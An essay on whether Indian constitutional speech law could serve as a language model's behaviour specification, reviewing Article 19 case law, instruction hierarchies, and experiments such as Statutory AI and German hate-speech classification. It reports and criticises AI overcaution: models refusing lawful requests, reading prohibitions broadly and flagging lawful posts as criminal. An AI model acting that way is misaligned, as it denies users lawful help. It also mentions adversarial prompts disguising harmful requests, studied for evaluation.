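# Indian constitutional speech law as a behaviour specification for language models

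## Model behaviour specifications and India's free speech clause

A behaviour specification is a written statement of how an AI language model should respond to users. Developers write one to settle in advance what the model may discuss, what it must refuse, and whose instructions prevail when they conflict. Some developers call it a model spec, and others a constitution. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it since.

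A private company that sets a model's rules decides what hundreds of millions of people, many of them in other countries, can get it to write. Some governments now support national models, which a company builds or adapts for one country, usually with state money, computing power or contracts. Such a model needs rules, and the country's own speech law is an obvious place to look for them. India is a good example because its Constitution protects speech in one clause and lists the permitted limits in the next, its Supreme Court has ruled on those limits since 1950, and Indian companies such as Krutrim and Sarvam already build models for local users. Researchers in legal alignment study the use of legal rules and methods to guide AI systems in general. The narrower question for India is whether court doctrine about what a state may forbid can also specify what a model should refuse.

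### Where a specification takes effect

A specification affects a model only when engineers act on it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not the methods that produce it. Written rules can affect what users see at four points: training, the system prompt, the output filter and evaluation.

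During training, developers show the model answers that follow the rules, or score its own answers against them, and adjust its numerical weights to make answers that follow the rules more likely. In critique and revision, a variant of this method, the model criticises its own draft against the rules and then rewrites it. Rules learned in training remain in the model wherever anyone runs it, but nobody can confirm by inspecting the weights that the model has learned a rule. OpenAI admits that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

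The system prompt is text that an operator places before the user's first message, often hidden from the user. An operator can change it quickly and vary it by country or by the user's age. It works only if the model gives it priority, so OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, the user's requests, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override.

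An output filter is a separate program that reads the model's answers and blocks those in forbidden categories, without changing the model itself. OpenAI treats this kind of monitoring and enforcement as part of the product and outside the Model Spec, so the Spec may not explain every refusal a user sees.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts that test whether models comply with 225 separate points in OpenAI's specification. A second model grades each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Each prompt has a short rubric stating what compliance means in that case. Guo and Wolfe found that the rubrics made grading more accurate, although in theory the grader should need only the specification. Testing a model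 against Indian law would also require rubrics, and somebody would have to decide what the law requires for each prompt, including on the many questions where Indian judges disagree.

### Article 19 and its eight grounds

Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution gives all citizens the right to freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) lets the state impose "reasonable restrictions" on that right by law, on any of eight grounds. Four of these grounds date, in some form, from the text that took effect in January 1950, and Parliament added the other four by amendment.

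| Ground today | How it entered Article 19(2) |
| --- | --- |
| Sovereignty and integrity of India | Added in 1963 |
| Security of the State | In the 1950 text, but only for matter that undermined state security or tended to overthrow the State |
| Friendly relations with foreign States | Added in 1951 |
| Public order | Added in 1951 |
| Decency or morality | In the 1950 text |
| Contempt of court | In the 1950 text |
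| Defamation | In the 1950 text, beside libel and slander |
| Incitement to an offence | Added in 1951 |

The Constituent Assembly, which wrote the Constitution between 1946 and 1949, had considered a different list. Justice V. Ramasubramanian traces the drafts in *Kaushal Kishor versus State of Uttar Pradesh & Ors* (2023), a Supreme Court judgment about offensive remarks by ministers. An interim report of April 1947 would have explicitly let legislatures punish seditious and blasphemous speech. The Assembly had removed both words by the time it adopted the final text in November 1949.

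The colonial offences survived independence. Maheshwari (2017), in *Collective Conservatism and the Constituent Assembly Debates*, argues that independent India kept and extended a large British apparatus of censorship. She writes that members of the Assembly thought of speech mainly as political speech, and reached agreement partly by putting off finer questions, including how to treat art. Article 19 therefore gives little direct help with poems and jokes, which are cases where a model needs guidance.

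In 1950 the government of Madras banned a Bombay weekly, *Cross Roads*, under a public order statute. The Supreme Court struck down the provision in *Romesh Thappar* because the Constitution then allowed limits on speech for the security of the State but not for public order in general. On the same day it rejected an order that forced a Delhi weekly to submit certain material to officials before printing. Parliament responded with the First Amendment, in force from 18 June 1951. In the statement of reasons accompanying the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Constitution (First Amendment) Act, 1951* (1951), the government complained that some courts had read the right broadly enough to excuse even advocacy of murder.

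Parliament added three grounds in 1951 and replaced the narrow language about overthrowing the State with the looser phrase "in the interests of". It also inserted the word "reasonable", which gave judges a standard for reviewing speech laws. *Section 3 in The Constitution (First Amendment) Act, 1951* (1951) backdated the new clause to the start of the Constitution. After demands for secession, especially in the south, a committee of the National Integration Council proposed the last ground, protection for the country's sovereignty and integrity. Parliament added it through *The Constitution (Sixteenth Amendment) Act, 1963* (1963).

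### Which rule outranks which

The Constitution ranks above every statute, and Article 13 makes a law void to the extent that it conflicts with a fundamental right. Statutes rank above ministry instructions on this subject because, as Ramasubramanian explains, a restriction on speech must rest on a law with statutory force, and an executive instruction is not enough.

The Supreme Court's interpretation of these texts binds all other courts in India under Article 141, and a larger bench prevails over a smaller one. A High Court's ruling binds the lower courts in its own territory and is only persuasive elsewhere. Two High Courts can therefore read the same offence differently until the Supreme Court settles the question. A developer who wants to apply an Indian rule has to record which court made it, how many judges sat, and whether a later bench has changed it.

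OpenAI's levels of authority also rank a rule by its source, but the two systems resolve conflicts differently. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction. Under Indian constitutional law, an invalid restriction is void and the speech stays lawful. A model that applied India's legal rules with OpenAI's default could therefore refuse to produce speech that a court would allow.

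### The speech offences

Most of the restrictions that matter to an ordinary speaker are in criminal law. On 1 July 2024 a new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, replaced the Indian Penal Code of 1860 and renumbered the offences, but most of the case law still uses the old numbers. In 2023 Ramasubramanian traced the old sections to the grounds listed in the last column.

| Old Penal Code | New code | Subject | Grounds for the old section |
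| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124A | 152 | Sedition; now acts endangering India's sovereignty, unity and integrity | Public order; decency and morality |
| 153A | 196 | Promoting enmity between groups | Public order; decency and morality |
| 153B | 197 | Assertions prejudicial to national integration | Sovereignty and integrity; public order; decency and morality |
| 295A | 299 | Deliberate and malicious outrage to religious feelings | Public order; decency and morality |
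| 298 | 302 | Words meant to wound religious feelings | Public order; decency and morality |
| 505 | 353 | Statements likely to cause public mischief | Sovereignty and integrity; incitement; public order |

Section 152 differs in substance from the old sedition offence, which punished exciting disaffection towards the government. It covers secession, armed rebellion, subversive activities and the encouragement of separatist feeling. A model that treated the two offences as identical would misstate the current law.

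The crimes also match the constitutional grounds only loosely. The judgment's full table lists more than twenty Penal Code provisions, but none appears under security of the State or friendly relations with foreign States, and sedition appears under decency and morality. Other statutes, such as the 1971 Act against insults to national honour, add further limits.

### Three proposals in one question

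Using India's speech law as a language model's specification can mean taking from it a list of refusals, a way of reasoning, or a duty to answer.

A list of refusals would turn each offence into a rule, and the model would decline whatever section 196 or section 299 punishes. A developer could put these rules at a level that no user can override. The list would be short and public, and testers could write prompts for every entry. But section 299 requires deliberate and malicious intention, and other offences depend on purpose or likely effect. OpenAI concedes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. A model that cannot check the elements of an offence is likely to judge by subject matter instead, and refuse both the historian who wants a summary of an inflammatory pamphlet and the agitator who wants a new one. Developers use the term over-refusal when a model refuses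 a request that its own rules, properly read, permit.

Under the reasoning proposal, the model, or the people who write its rules, would treat a refusal as a restriction on speech and apply the tests judges use to decide whether a restriction is valid. These tests cover which ground the refusal serves, what statute supports it, how closely the words connect to the feared harm, and whether something milder would do. For public order, the Supreme Court requires a fairly close connection between the words and the harm. OpenAI's Model Spec could accommodate these tests, since it already lists considerations for grey areas, and the company compares it to a constitution that needs case law around it.

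The Supreme Court acknowledged this difficulty in 1952. In *State of Madras v. V. G. Row*, the judges said that reasonableness depends on the right at stake, the purpose of the restriction, the urgency of the evil it addresses, whether the restriction is disproportionate, and conditions at the time. They added that a judge's own "social philosophy" and "scale of values" would inevitably play an important part. The test does not supply those values, so a model that applies it has to get them from somewhere else. Courts also hear both sides and work from a record of facts. Lawyers could avoid some of these problems by applying the test beforehand and writing the results into the specification as examples, though the model would then be following the lawyers' rulings more than the doctrine.

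A duty to answer would require the model to help with any speech that no valid law forbids. OpenAI chose to make a milder commitment in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, promising freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". In one of its worked examples, the assistant drafts a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking for an ethical justification. A duty under Article 19 would be much stronger, since the developer could not revise it at will. It would also cover much lawful but unpleasant speech, such as crude personal abuse that does not amount to an offence.

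The choice affects how a model responds when, for example, a user asks for a rude limerick about a holy man. A model given a list of refusals would probably decline, because the topic resembles what section 299 covers. A model applying the judges' tests would consider the wording, the purpose and the likely audience. A model with a duty to answer would write the limerick unless the request actually amounted to an offence.

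### Whom the law addresses

All three proposals share a problem, which is that Indian speech law is not addressed to AI assistants. Article 19(2) limits the restrictions that legislatures may place on speech. It does not itself prohibit any speech, and a ground restricts speakers only if a statute has been enacted under it. A model that treated the eight grounds as prohibitions might refuse to criticise a foreign government for the sake of friendly relations, although the Supreme Court's table lists no Penal Code offence under that ground.

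The criminal code prohibits people from saying or publishing certain things, and its definitions assume a human speaker with a state of mind. When a user asks a model for a draft and later posts it, the user is the obvious speaker, and the draft may have been harmless in the private conversation where it began. The wording of these offences does not settle whether the developer could also be liable, as a publisher or for helping. A cautious company may have its model refuse such requests because of that uncertainty, but it is then managing its own legal risk rather than applying a rule that the law has set for assistants.

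A language model has no right to speak under Article 19(1)(a), which protects only citizens. The better argument for a duty to answer relies on the user's right, which includes seeking information and acquiring ideas, as Justice B. V. Nagarathna notes in her separate opinion in *Kaushal Kishor*. A refusal affects that interest, but for most of the Constitution's history a citizen could assert Article 19 only against the state.

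### Kaushal Kishor and the private refusal

*Kaushal Kishor* put that limit in doubt. In July 2016 a gang robbed the petitioner's family on a highway in Uttar Pradesh and raped his wife and young daughter. A state minister called the incident a political conspiracy, and the petitioner went to the Supreme Court. The Court heard the case together with one from Kerala about another minister's demeaning remarks on women. Five judges considered five questions, two of which matter for a model. One was whether the state can restrict speech on grounds outside Article 19(2), and the other was whether a citizen can enforce Article 19 against a private party.

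All five judges agreed that the list of grounds is exhaustive. Ramasubramanian, writing for four of them, held that neither the state nor a court can add a restriction by invoking another fundamental right. He relied on *Sakal Papers*, a 1962 decision on a government scheme that tied a newspaper's page count to its price. The government defended the scheme as business regulation in the interest of the general public, but the Court held that this interest is not a ground for limiting speech.

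This list limits what a specification can present as a requirement of Indian constitutional law. It does not include falsehood as such, rudeness or political imbalance. A developer may still have good reasons to avoid them, but it should present those rules as its own policy. The list is less closed than it sounds, however, because the same judgment approves earlier decisions that balanced speech against privacy, a fair trial, and a neighbour's freedom from loudspeakers. One of those decisions, *Sahara*, describes the right to a fair trial as a valid restriction on speech in its own right. Nagarathna agreed that the grounds are exhaustive, but she also placed derogatory speech with little social value outside Article 19(1)(a) altogether. A model that followed her could refuse a good deal without naming any ground, because it would treat that speech as unprotected from the start.

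The Court held by four to one that a citizen can enforce Article 19 and Article 21 (the right to life and personal liberty) against persons other than the state, which lawyers call horizontal effect. Ramasubramanian pointed out that several fundamental rights, such as the ban on untouchability, already bind private people, and he listed decisions in which the Court had held private employers, polluters and an airline accountable for violations.

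Read literally, the holding lets an Indian user argue that a developer whose chatbot refuses a request has interfered with the freedom to express or receive ideas, and that no valid law required it to. But none of the Indian decisions in the majority's survey makes a private company carry or assist someone's speech. The nearest analogy is the American case *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), in which a company that owned a whole town could not keep out a woman distributing religious pamphlets. A developer would answer that a chatbot is one tool among many and that declining to help someone write is not the same as silencing them.

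Refusals would also be hard to justify, because Article 19(2) allows restrictions that the state makes by law, and a company's terms of service are not law. If Article 19 bound developers as it binds the government, nearly every refusal not based on a statute would be unconstitutional, including a refusal to write cruel but lawful abuse about a private person. The majority is unlikely to have meant this. Under the judgment, rights apply case by case, according to the nature of the right and the extent of the private party's obligation, but there is no test for what a private party must do for a speaker.

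Nagarathna dissented on horizontal effect. In her view, a private person may owe a duty with the same content as a fundamental right, but the duty comes from common law or statute, and the injured person must sue in the ordinary courts. She made an exception for unlawful detention, where the constitutional courts can order a private captor to produce the prisoner. She argued that if Articles 19 and 21 bound everyone, the Court's long effort to define which bodies count as "the State" would have been pointless. She also argued that constitutional courts are badly placed to resolve disputed facts between private parties. On this view, a user whom a chatbot had refused would need a claim based on a contract, a statute or a recognised civil wrong, and an ordinary refusal to help with writing will seldom give rise to one.

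The majority and the dissent both quote the same passage from *Puttaswamy*, the Court's 2017 privacy judgment, but draw opposite conclusions from it. According to that passage, a person whose privacy a non-state actor invades can bring a common law action in an ordinary court, which fits the dissent better than the majority. The majority's answer is still the law, so a specification that followed precedent would have to adopt it. That answer leaves open what a developer owes its users.

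A state-run model would raise a simpler question, because Article 19 binds the state on any view. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled against the Life Insurance Corporation, a public body that had refused to print a critic's reply in its in-house magazine. A government chatbot's refusal could lead to a similar claim. Private companies that receive public support are harder to classify. Nagarathna cites a 2019 decision, *Ramakrishna Mission*, under which state regulation, modest aid and concessions do not subject a private body to the High Courts' power to issue constitutional orders. On that reasoning, a start-up that trains its model on subsidised processors would remain a private party.

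## The French penal code experiment and the case for using law

A developer who adopts a country's speech law takes on rules written for human speakers and case law that even lawyers find hard to apply. Writing its own rules, as OpenAI does, would be simpler. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the reasons for using law anyway. They define legal alignment as research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, and divide it into three lines of work. The first uses the content of legal rules as a target for a model's behaviour. The second borrows the methods judges use to interpret rules, so that a model can apply an unclear instruction to an unforeseen situation. The third uses legal relationships as patterns for AI systems, such as the relationship in which an agent owes loyalty to the person it acts for.

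For speech, a model would get a list of things to refuse from legal rules and a way of reasoning from judges' methods. None of the three lines of work entitles a user to an answer when the law permits one.

### The argument for law

The main argument for using law is that legislatures in a democracy pass it in public and voters can remove the people who passed it, whereas a company's staff write a model's specification, usually with little outside input. Boeglin, who also worked on the survey, argues in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) that law in a democracy has a better claim to legitimacy than any competing set of rules, even with faults such as gerrymandered seats. The paper quotes the researcher John Nay, who wrote in 2023 that democracy already has a widely accepted way to find out people's values, combine them and keep the result current.

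This argument suits national models in particular. Boeglin observes that some governments want their own AI systems because they doubt that American ones reflect their values, and that a developer could tune a model differently for each country's law. He adds that this has drawbacks as well as benefits, since some countries' laws discriminate. Colonial governments wrote most of India's speech offences, which weakens the law's claim to legitimacy. But Parliament kept them when it passed the new criminal code, and the courts can review them against the Constitution.

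People can also challenge the law. The publisher of *Cross Roads* could take the Madras government to court, and the judges had to explain their decision. A user who objects to a chatbot's refusal can complain to the developer, but the developer does not have to give reasons. Kolt and colleagues add that legal disputes make legal rules more detailed over time, while a model specification usually offers only a few worked examples for each principle.

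A third advantage is that the law a model follows updates "automatically" (the quotation marks are Kolt and colleagues' own) as legislatures and courts change it. They concede that law often lags behind technology and that engineers still have to get each change into the model. A model trained mostly on text from before July 2024 might still cite section 124A, the old sedition offence. Updates can also make a model more restrictive. When Parliament widened the permitted restrictions on speech in 1951, a model tied to Indian law would have had to follow.

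Finally, Boeglin argues that law is easier to teach than ethics, because statutes and case reports contain many examples with authoritative answers, and because lawyers agree about legality more often than people agree about right and wrong. As evidence, he notes that American appeal courts affirm federal trial courts over 90% of the time. That figure overstates the agreement, since appeal courts defer to the trial judge on many questions instead of deciding them afresh.

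*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares precedent with training data. A judge looks for a pattern in earlier cases and extends it to new facts. When several extensions fit equally well, the judge falls back on values such as fairness. A language model also extends patterns from earlier examples, and its developers have to supply the values it uses when those patterns allow more than one answer. Caputo limits the comparison to common law systems, where earlier rulings bind later courts. India has such a system and France does not, so Indian law would be a better test of whether precedent can guide a model. However, the best-known attempt to guide a model with law used only French statutes.

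### Statutory AI step by step

Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, asked whether existing laws define harm well enough that nobody has to write new rules for a model. They work at JustAI, a French company, and INSA Rouen Normandie, an engineering school. They believe that theirs is the first experiment to put existing legal provisions into a critique and revision loop, which works as follows:

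1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorts each prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, fraud, physical or psychological violence, and fraudulent abuse of a vulnerable person.
2. A lookup table supplies the articles of the French Penal Code for that theme. The researchers chose these articles by hand, fourteen in all, and translated them into English.
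3. The model under test, which has already answered the prompt without guidance, reads the articles and criticises its own answer against them, reasoning in steps.
4. The same model rewrites the answer to remove harmful or unlawful content, citing the articles where appropriate.

The whole method runs while the model is answering and doesn't change its weights. It therefore belongs in the product, alongside an output filter, and adds computing time to each answer.

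Delage and colleagues compared the method with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI uses the same kind of loop, but the model criticises its answer against general principles written by Anthropic's researchers, drawing one at random each time. Anthropic's version then trains the model on the revised answers. Delage and colleagues left out that stage, and ran four rounds of critique and revision for Constitutional AI and one for their own method.

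Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the older collections of harmful prompts, which asked for dangerous help openly. The researchers therefore took 1,000 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, from a newer collection. About 80% of that collection fitted the five themes. The researchers left out the rest, which included prompts about assisted murder, false historical events and explicit sex. To check the classifier that sorted the prompts, people labelled 278 of them by hand. In every category, the classifier found at least 95% of the prompts that belonged there, and at least 82% of the prompts it put there did belong.

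The experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the small French model Mistral 7B, and a 30-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers at each stage.

| Model tested | Judge | Before | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
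| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3 | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-5 | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 42.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 30B | GPT-5 | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

Statutory AI left a smaller share of answers harmful than Constitutional AI in all six comparisons, by 7.7 to 12.5 percentage points. It also took less than half the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took about 44 seconds per prompt, compared with 101 for Constitutional AI. Gemini was the classifier, one of the models tested and one of the judges, which could have biased the results, but GPT-5 ranked the methods in the same order.

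### What the French result leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that a model can use statutes to catch harmful answers to disguised requests, but much weaker evidence that speech law can determine what a model should refuse, because the fourteen articles contain very little speech law. The only article listed under discrimination, 225-1, defines unequal treatment of people. France's main offences of incitement to hatred and racial insult are in its press law of 1881, which the researchers did not use. They also used no court decisions, so the model had no examples of French judges limiting an offence or acquitting a speaker.

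Even the articles used in the experiment seem to have served mainly as topic labels. Article 226-13, the only one supplied for confidential information, punishes a person who discloses a secret entrusted to them through their position, profession or a temporary assignment. Most people who ask a chatbot for someone's private details hold no such position. A lawyer applying the article would usually find no offence, but the model was supposed to treat these requests as a reason to revise.

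The wording of the prompts pushed it the same way. The critique prompt asks whether the answer could potentially lead to a violation of any article, "even minimally". Indian law instead requires a fairly close connection between words and disorder. Nearly any heated political speech could lead to an offence through some remote chain of events, and that would be enough under the French prompt.

The revision prompt goes beyond the law. It rules out anything that could encourage harmful or unethical actions as well as illegal ones, "even in a fictional or creative context". That makes sense for adversarial prompts, which often wrap a dangerous request in a story, but far less for a crime novelist's requests. In one published explanation, a judge praised a revised answer for declining to continue a harmful scenario. The stricter prompt also makes it hard to identify what caused the improvement,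 because the statutory version differed from Constitutional AI in its legal articles and its sorting by theme as well, and Delage and colleagues did not test these changes separately. They leave open whether the theme labels alone would work as well, though their early evidence suggests that the full articles help, especially with weaker models.

The largest gap for a speech specification is that the experiment did not measure over-refusal. Every prompt came from a collection meant to draw out harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would have had a harmful-answer rate of zero. The judges also gave a second score that was supposed to fall if a revised answer became evasive or much less relevant. But in all twelve published results, that score and the percentage of harmful answers add up to exactly 100, so the second score gives no separate information about usefulness.

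An Indian version that tested court doctrine would need different materials. For section 299, the model would need the rulings that explain "deliberate and malicious" as well as the text of the offence. In the critique step, it would judge whether a court would uphold a restriction on the particular words at issue. The prompts would have to include lawful requests that sound unlawful, such as the historian's request about the inflammatory pamphlet. Delage and colleagues published their code and prompts, so replacing the French articles would be easy, but paying lawyers to decide which answers Indian law allows would be expensive.

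### Inconsistent readings of the same rule

Models can interpret the same rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rewrote 56 principles from an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude models as plain rules, then asked five open models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, one on equal treatment and the other on a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

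The researchers measured disagreement as entropy. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y on a conversation, their disagreement is D = −Σ P(y) log P(y). With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With one dissenter among twelve, D is about 0.41.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies from law. For the first, they wrote twelve instructions based on canons of construction, the standard rules courts use to read statutes. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, by its text, another was to read it broadly, by its purpose, and the other ten followed more specific canons. They tested the instructions on the five rules the models had disagreed about most. Disagreement was at or near its highest without any instruction, so giving the models a method usually reduced it. The benefit varied by rule. Many of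 the canons reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy was to reword the rule, as a legislature or agency might do after a confusing case. The interpreters were one model following each of the twelve instructions in turn. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that reduced disagreement and that most of their seven human reviewers thought did not substantially change the rule's meaning. Rewording had a large effect on 5,000 new conversations.

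| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Reworded duty | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | Respect them | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | Respect the right | Include no content that violates the right | 0.317 | 0.051 |
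| Overall threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The change to the free expression rule matters most for a model based on Article 19. A duty to respect free expression could give the model a reason to help a user say something unpopular, but the reworded rule only requires it to leave certain content out. The interpreters agreed more because the rewording turned the rule into a prohibition, which is easier to check, and removed the part that might have supported a duty to answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its makers intended.

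They also found that all five models tended to read rules broadly when given no instructions on interpretation. Reading a prohibition broadly produces more refusals, whereas courts traditionally read criminal offences narrowly, in favour of the accused. Most of the models, however, leaned towards a narrow reading of a rule against toxicity and racism. A developer who uses criminal offences as rules should still tell the model to read them narrowly, and check that it does.

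Judges also disagree about what speech offences mean, but appeals and binding precedent limit the disagreement. A developer who copies the text of an offence into a prompt also copies its ambiguity, and has no appeals process to limit it.

### Models applying speech law to posts

Several studies have tested models on the narrower task of deciding whether a post breaks a speech law. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) used section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which resembles India's offence of promoting enmity between groups. Section 130(1) punishes incitement to hatred, or calls for violent or arbitrary measures, against a protected group, but only if the manner is suited to disturbing the public peace. The test set held real and invented German social media posts, labelled by trained lay annotators. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were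 criminal, and recall is the share of criminal posts that the model flagged.

Von Cossel tried three methods on 868 posts. In the simplest, the prompt only named the offence and asked for a yes or no. The second used a longer prompt that added the text of the statute, definitions of each element and an instruction to work through them in order. In the third, called Rulemapping, a legal researcher drew the offence as a decision tree, the model answered a separate question about each element, and an ordinary program combined the answers. The table shows precision first and recall second.

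| Model | Offence named | Statute and definitions supplied | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| OSS 120B | 0.34 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

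With either kind of prompt, most of the posts that the models called criminal were lawful. Adding the law made little difference, which is a reason for caution about any method that relies on pasting legal articles into a prompt. An earlier benchmark on 150 of the same posts, which von Cossel cites, also found that more legal context can give worse results than a simpler prompt. Overall accuracy with the prompts still ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 despite these false positives, but only because most of the posts were lawful and easy to recognise as such.

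Von Cossel blames scope drift, his term for a model treating offensive speech as illegal speech. For example, many of the models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, although the prompt asked only about section 130(1) and a different subsection covers denial. The decision tree helped because one missing element was enough to clear a post. One post said that ethnic Germans deserve to be wiped out. It calls for violence against a protected group, but under the legal commentary that von Cossel follows, it is not suited to disturbing the public peace because the majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion.

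The decision tree results warrant caution. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind Rulemapping, and lay labels may not match what a court would rule. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o's precision with the tree was only 0.62, though this estimate is rough because just nine of the posts were criminal. GPT-5 mini missed most of the criminal posts when using the tree. All six models are well behind the current best, and newer models may confuse offence with illegality less often.

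Other studies also find that models have trouble with legal thresholds, but they don't always agree on the direction of the error. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) reports that models judging whether hate speech was prosecutable often ignored the legal text they were given and relied on what they had learned in pretraining. Those models leaned towards "not prosecutable", as did the human experts. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) had legal experts label posts against eleven possible definitions of hate speech, because most earlier detection systems did not use a legally enforceable definition. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German competition on defamation offences, notes that current systems only partly meet the thresholds in national law.

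The nearest test of constitutional reasoning is *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-5.4 the facts of free expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. That court asks whether a restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. On 22 cases, the model predicted the ruling correctly 82% of the time with a basic prompt and 77% of the time with a prompt that set out a legal expert's step-by-step method, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%.

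The expert's method did make the reasoning look better. Law students rated how fully the model covered each step at 4.45 out of 5, up from 3.95 with the basic prompt. A specification that tells a model to go through the judges' tests could likewise produce fuller explanations without more correct decisions, though the sample is too small to prove this. The model also worked from about 5,000 words of facts and national law that the Court had already set out, an advantage a chatbot lacks.

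No published study appears to have tested models on real posts against India's speech offences. The closest Indian work measures other things. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) tests Hindi hate speech detectors, but it uses a United Nations definition that covers pejorative language about a person's identity and does not require intention or any risk of disorder. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) trains one model on questions about the Indian Constitution and uses it to steer another model's answers. Its printed sample questions concern Articles 14 to 17, on equality and untouchability. Until someone tests models against the speech offences, there is no accuracy figure to support a claim that a model follows Indian speech law, and the German results are a reason to expect false alarms.

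### The lower-bound reply

One objection to legal alignment is that law is too lenient, because it leaves much cruel or reckless behaviour unpunished. Another is that law is too strict, because obeying every law to the letter is sometimes harmful. Kolt and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that an AI system should at least obey the law, and that its developers can ask more of it. They largely accept the second, noting that legal systems excuse some violations and that civil disobedience is sometimes right.

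Boeglin suggests that a model could treat law as a guide and focus on serious risks of breaking rules that carry real penalties and that authorities regularly enforce. This advice is awkward for speech because police can open a case that a court later throws out. A model that relied on enforcement patterns would learn what gets people into trouble, which may be much broader than what the law forbids.

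The lower-bound reply is convincing for fraud or violence. Few people would object if a model refused to help with a legal but dishonest sales script, so a developer can safely add rules above the legal minimum. In speech law, however, criminal offences mark out speech that the model should not help with, but Article 19(2) also limits how much speech the state may forbid. A model that refused every joke about religion would meet the lower bound, and the constitutional protection would have no effect on it.

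A model may also set the lower bound higher than the law does. In von Cossel's test, GPT-o1 with the simplest prompt flagged nearly three times as many posts as were criminal. A developer who adopted the offences as a minimum and then added company policies would make a model that already over-applied the law even more cautious.

A specification could correct for this by requiring the model, when no valid offence covers a request, either to help or to tell the user that the refusal is company policy. The argument from legitimacy supports this rule as much as it supports the refusals, because the Constitution that permits the offences also limits them. Testers would then have to report two error rates, one for unlawful help and one for refusals of lawful requests. The French figure of 3.6% is at best an estimate of the first rate.

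## Public order: from the Lohia case to Shreya Singhal

A tester counting a model's refusals of lawful requests has to know which requests are lawful. For political speech in India, that often depends on public order, the ground in Article 19(2) that covers disturbance of the community at large. The Supreme Court developed its meaning in cases about a tax protest, a detained politician, a revolutionary speech, a film and a law on offensive messages. In three of these cases, the judges were deciding whether a statute was valid. A model has to judge a particular piece of writing, so a developer must adapt the Court's tests before using them.

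### The proximity test

In 1954 the northern state of Uttar Pradesh raised the rates farmers paid for canal water. Ram Manohar Lohia, general secretary of the Socialist Party, urged audiences at two public meetings not to pay the increase. Police arrested him, and the state prosecuted him under a 1932 law against urging anyone to withhold or delay money owed to the government, a local authority or a landlord. The British had introduced that law to counter the Congress Party's campaign of refusing to pay taxes. The High Court released Lohia, and the state appealed to get a ruling on whether the law was valid.

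In *The Superintendent, Central Prison, Fatehgarh vs. Ram Manohar Lohia* (1960), five judges of the Supreme Court of India struck down the provision. Justice K. Subba Rao, who wrote the judgment, was troubled by its breadth. Under it, a lawyer who advised a client to withhold a disputed tax until a court ruled committed the same offence as the organiser of a mass campaign.

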